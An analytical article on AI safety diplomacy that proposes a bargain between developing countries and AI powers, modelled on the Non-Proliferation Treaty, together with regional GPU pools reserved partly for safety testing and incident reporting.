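In a bargain over AI safety, developing countries could offer votes for international verification, strict rules for data centres on their territory and access to their markets. In return they could ask for computing power, training and a guarantee that safety rules wouldn't cut them off from useful AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Most countries renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The treaty has helped to keep the number of nuclear states small, though many members complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain. AI would be harder to police because people can copy software far more easily than enriched uranium.

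Developing countries have been disappointed over money as well. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer ones by 2020, but reached the target two years late. A government asked to accept limits on AI in exchange for a future fund could reasonably want the money first.

The larger obstacle is that the United States and China do not need the votes of small states. Chatham House expects that the UN process that began with the Dialogue will be unable to bind either country. It sees more promise in groups of countries that pool computing resources or agree on practical standards. Brazil, for example, plans to support 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. In July Costa Rica proposed a minimum level of compatibility between national rules by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports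 that other countries can use, and tests in many languages. These measures would help governments notice danger sooner and compare what they find, but they would not stop a reckless developer.

The proposed GPU pools would be a good place to try a small version of the bargain. Donors could pay for the chips on the condition that the region reserved some for safety tests and shared its reports of serious incidents. A pool meant to give countries basic computing power would be far too small to train a frontier model, so it would add little to the danger. Governments could also use it to check a company's safety claims for themselves before buying its product.
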